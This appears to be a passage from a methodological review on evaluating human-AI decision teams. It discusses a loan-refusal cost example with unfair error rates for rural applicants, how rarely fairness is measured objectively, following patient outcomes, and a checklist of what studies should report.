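The teams have almost the same accuracy, but Team A wrongly refuses good borrowers from rural areas three times as often as those from cities. If the bank loses $200 on a bad loan and $50 on a wrong refusal, its total cost, including officer time, is $1,900 with Team A and $2,250 with Team B. The bank would save money with Team A, partly at the expense of rural applicants who would be refused loans they could have repaid. The calculation omits their losses because it includes only the bank's costs.

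Researchers could add an estimate of what a refusal costs the applicant. They could also set a minimum standard of fairness, such as similar rates of wrong refusal in both groups, before comparing costs. A minimum standard seems more suitable here, because otherwise a large enough saving for the bank could justify almost any unfairness.

Few researchers have measured fairness in this way. In the tables of Lai and colleagues, we count eight papers in which researchers asked participants how fair the AI or its decisions seemed. Only two papers, both by Green and Chen, include an objective measure of bias in people's decisions. A system can seem fair to the person using it and still lead to more errors for one group. Lai and colleagues call for future work to consider what matters to the people a decision affects.

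Sometimes researchers also need to follow the people affected by a decision after it is made. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a doctor may receive the AI's alert, but its purpose is to improve the patient's health. If the doctor responds correctly but the hospital has no treatment available, a study that scores only the doctor's decision will record a success even though the patient wasn't helped.

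### What a study should report

Not every study can measure everything, but most could report the following:

- The main outcome, along with any floor, chosen before the results were known.
- The results for the person, the AI and the team on comparable cases, with confidence intervals.
- The number of errors of each type, how serious they were and which groups of people they affected.
- How often participants accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.
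- The mean and median time per case, and any work that moved to other people.
- Participants' experience of the task, separate from their opinion of the AI, with the exact questions.
- Any weights or prices, and the values at which the preferred arrangement would change.
- How participants were paid, how long they used the AI and whether they learned the right answers.
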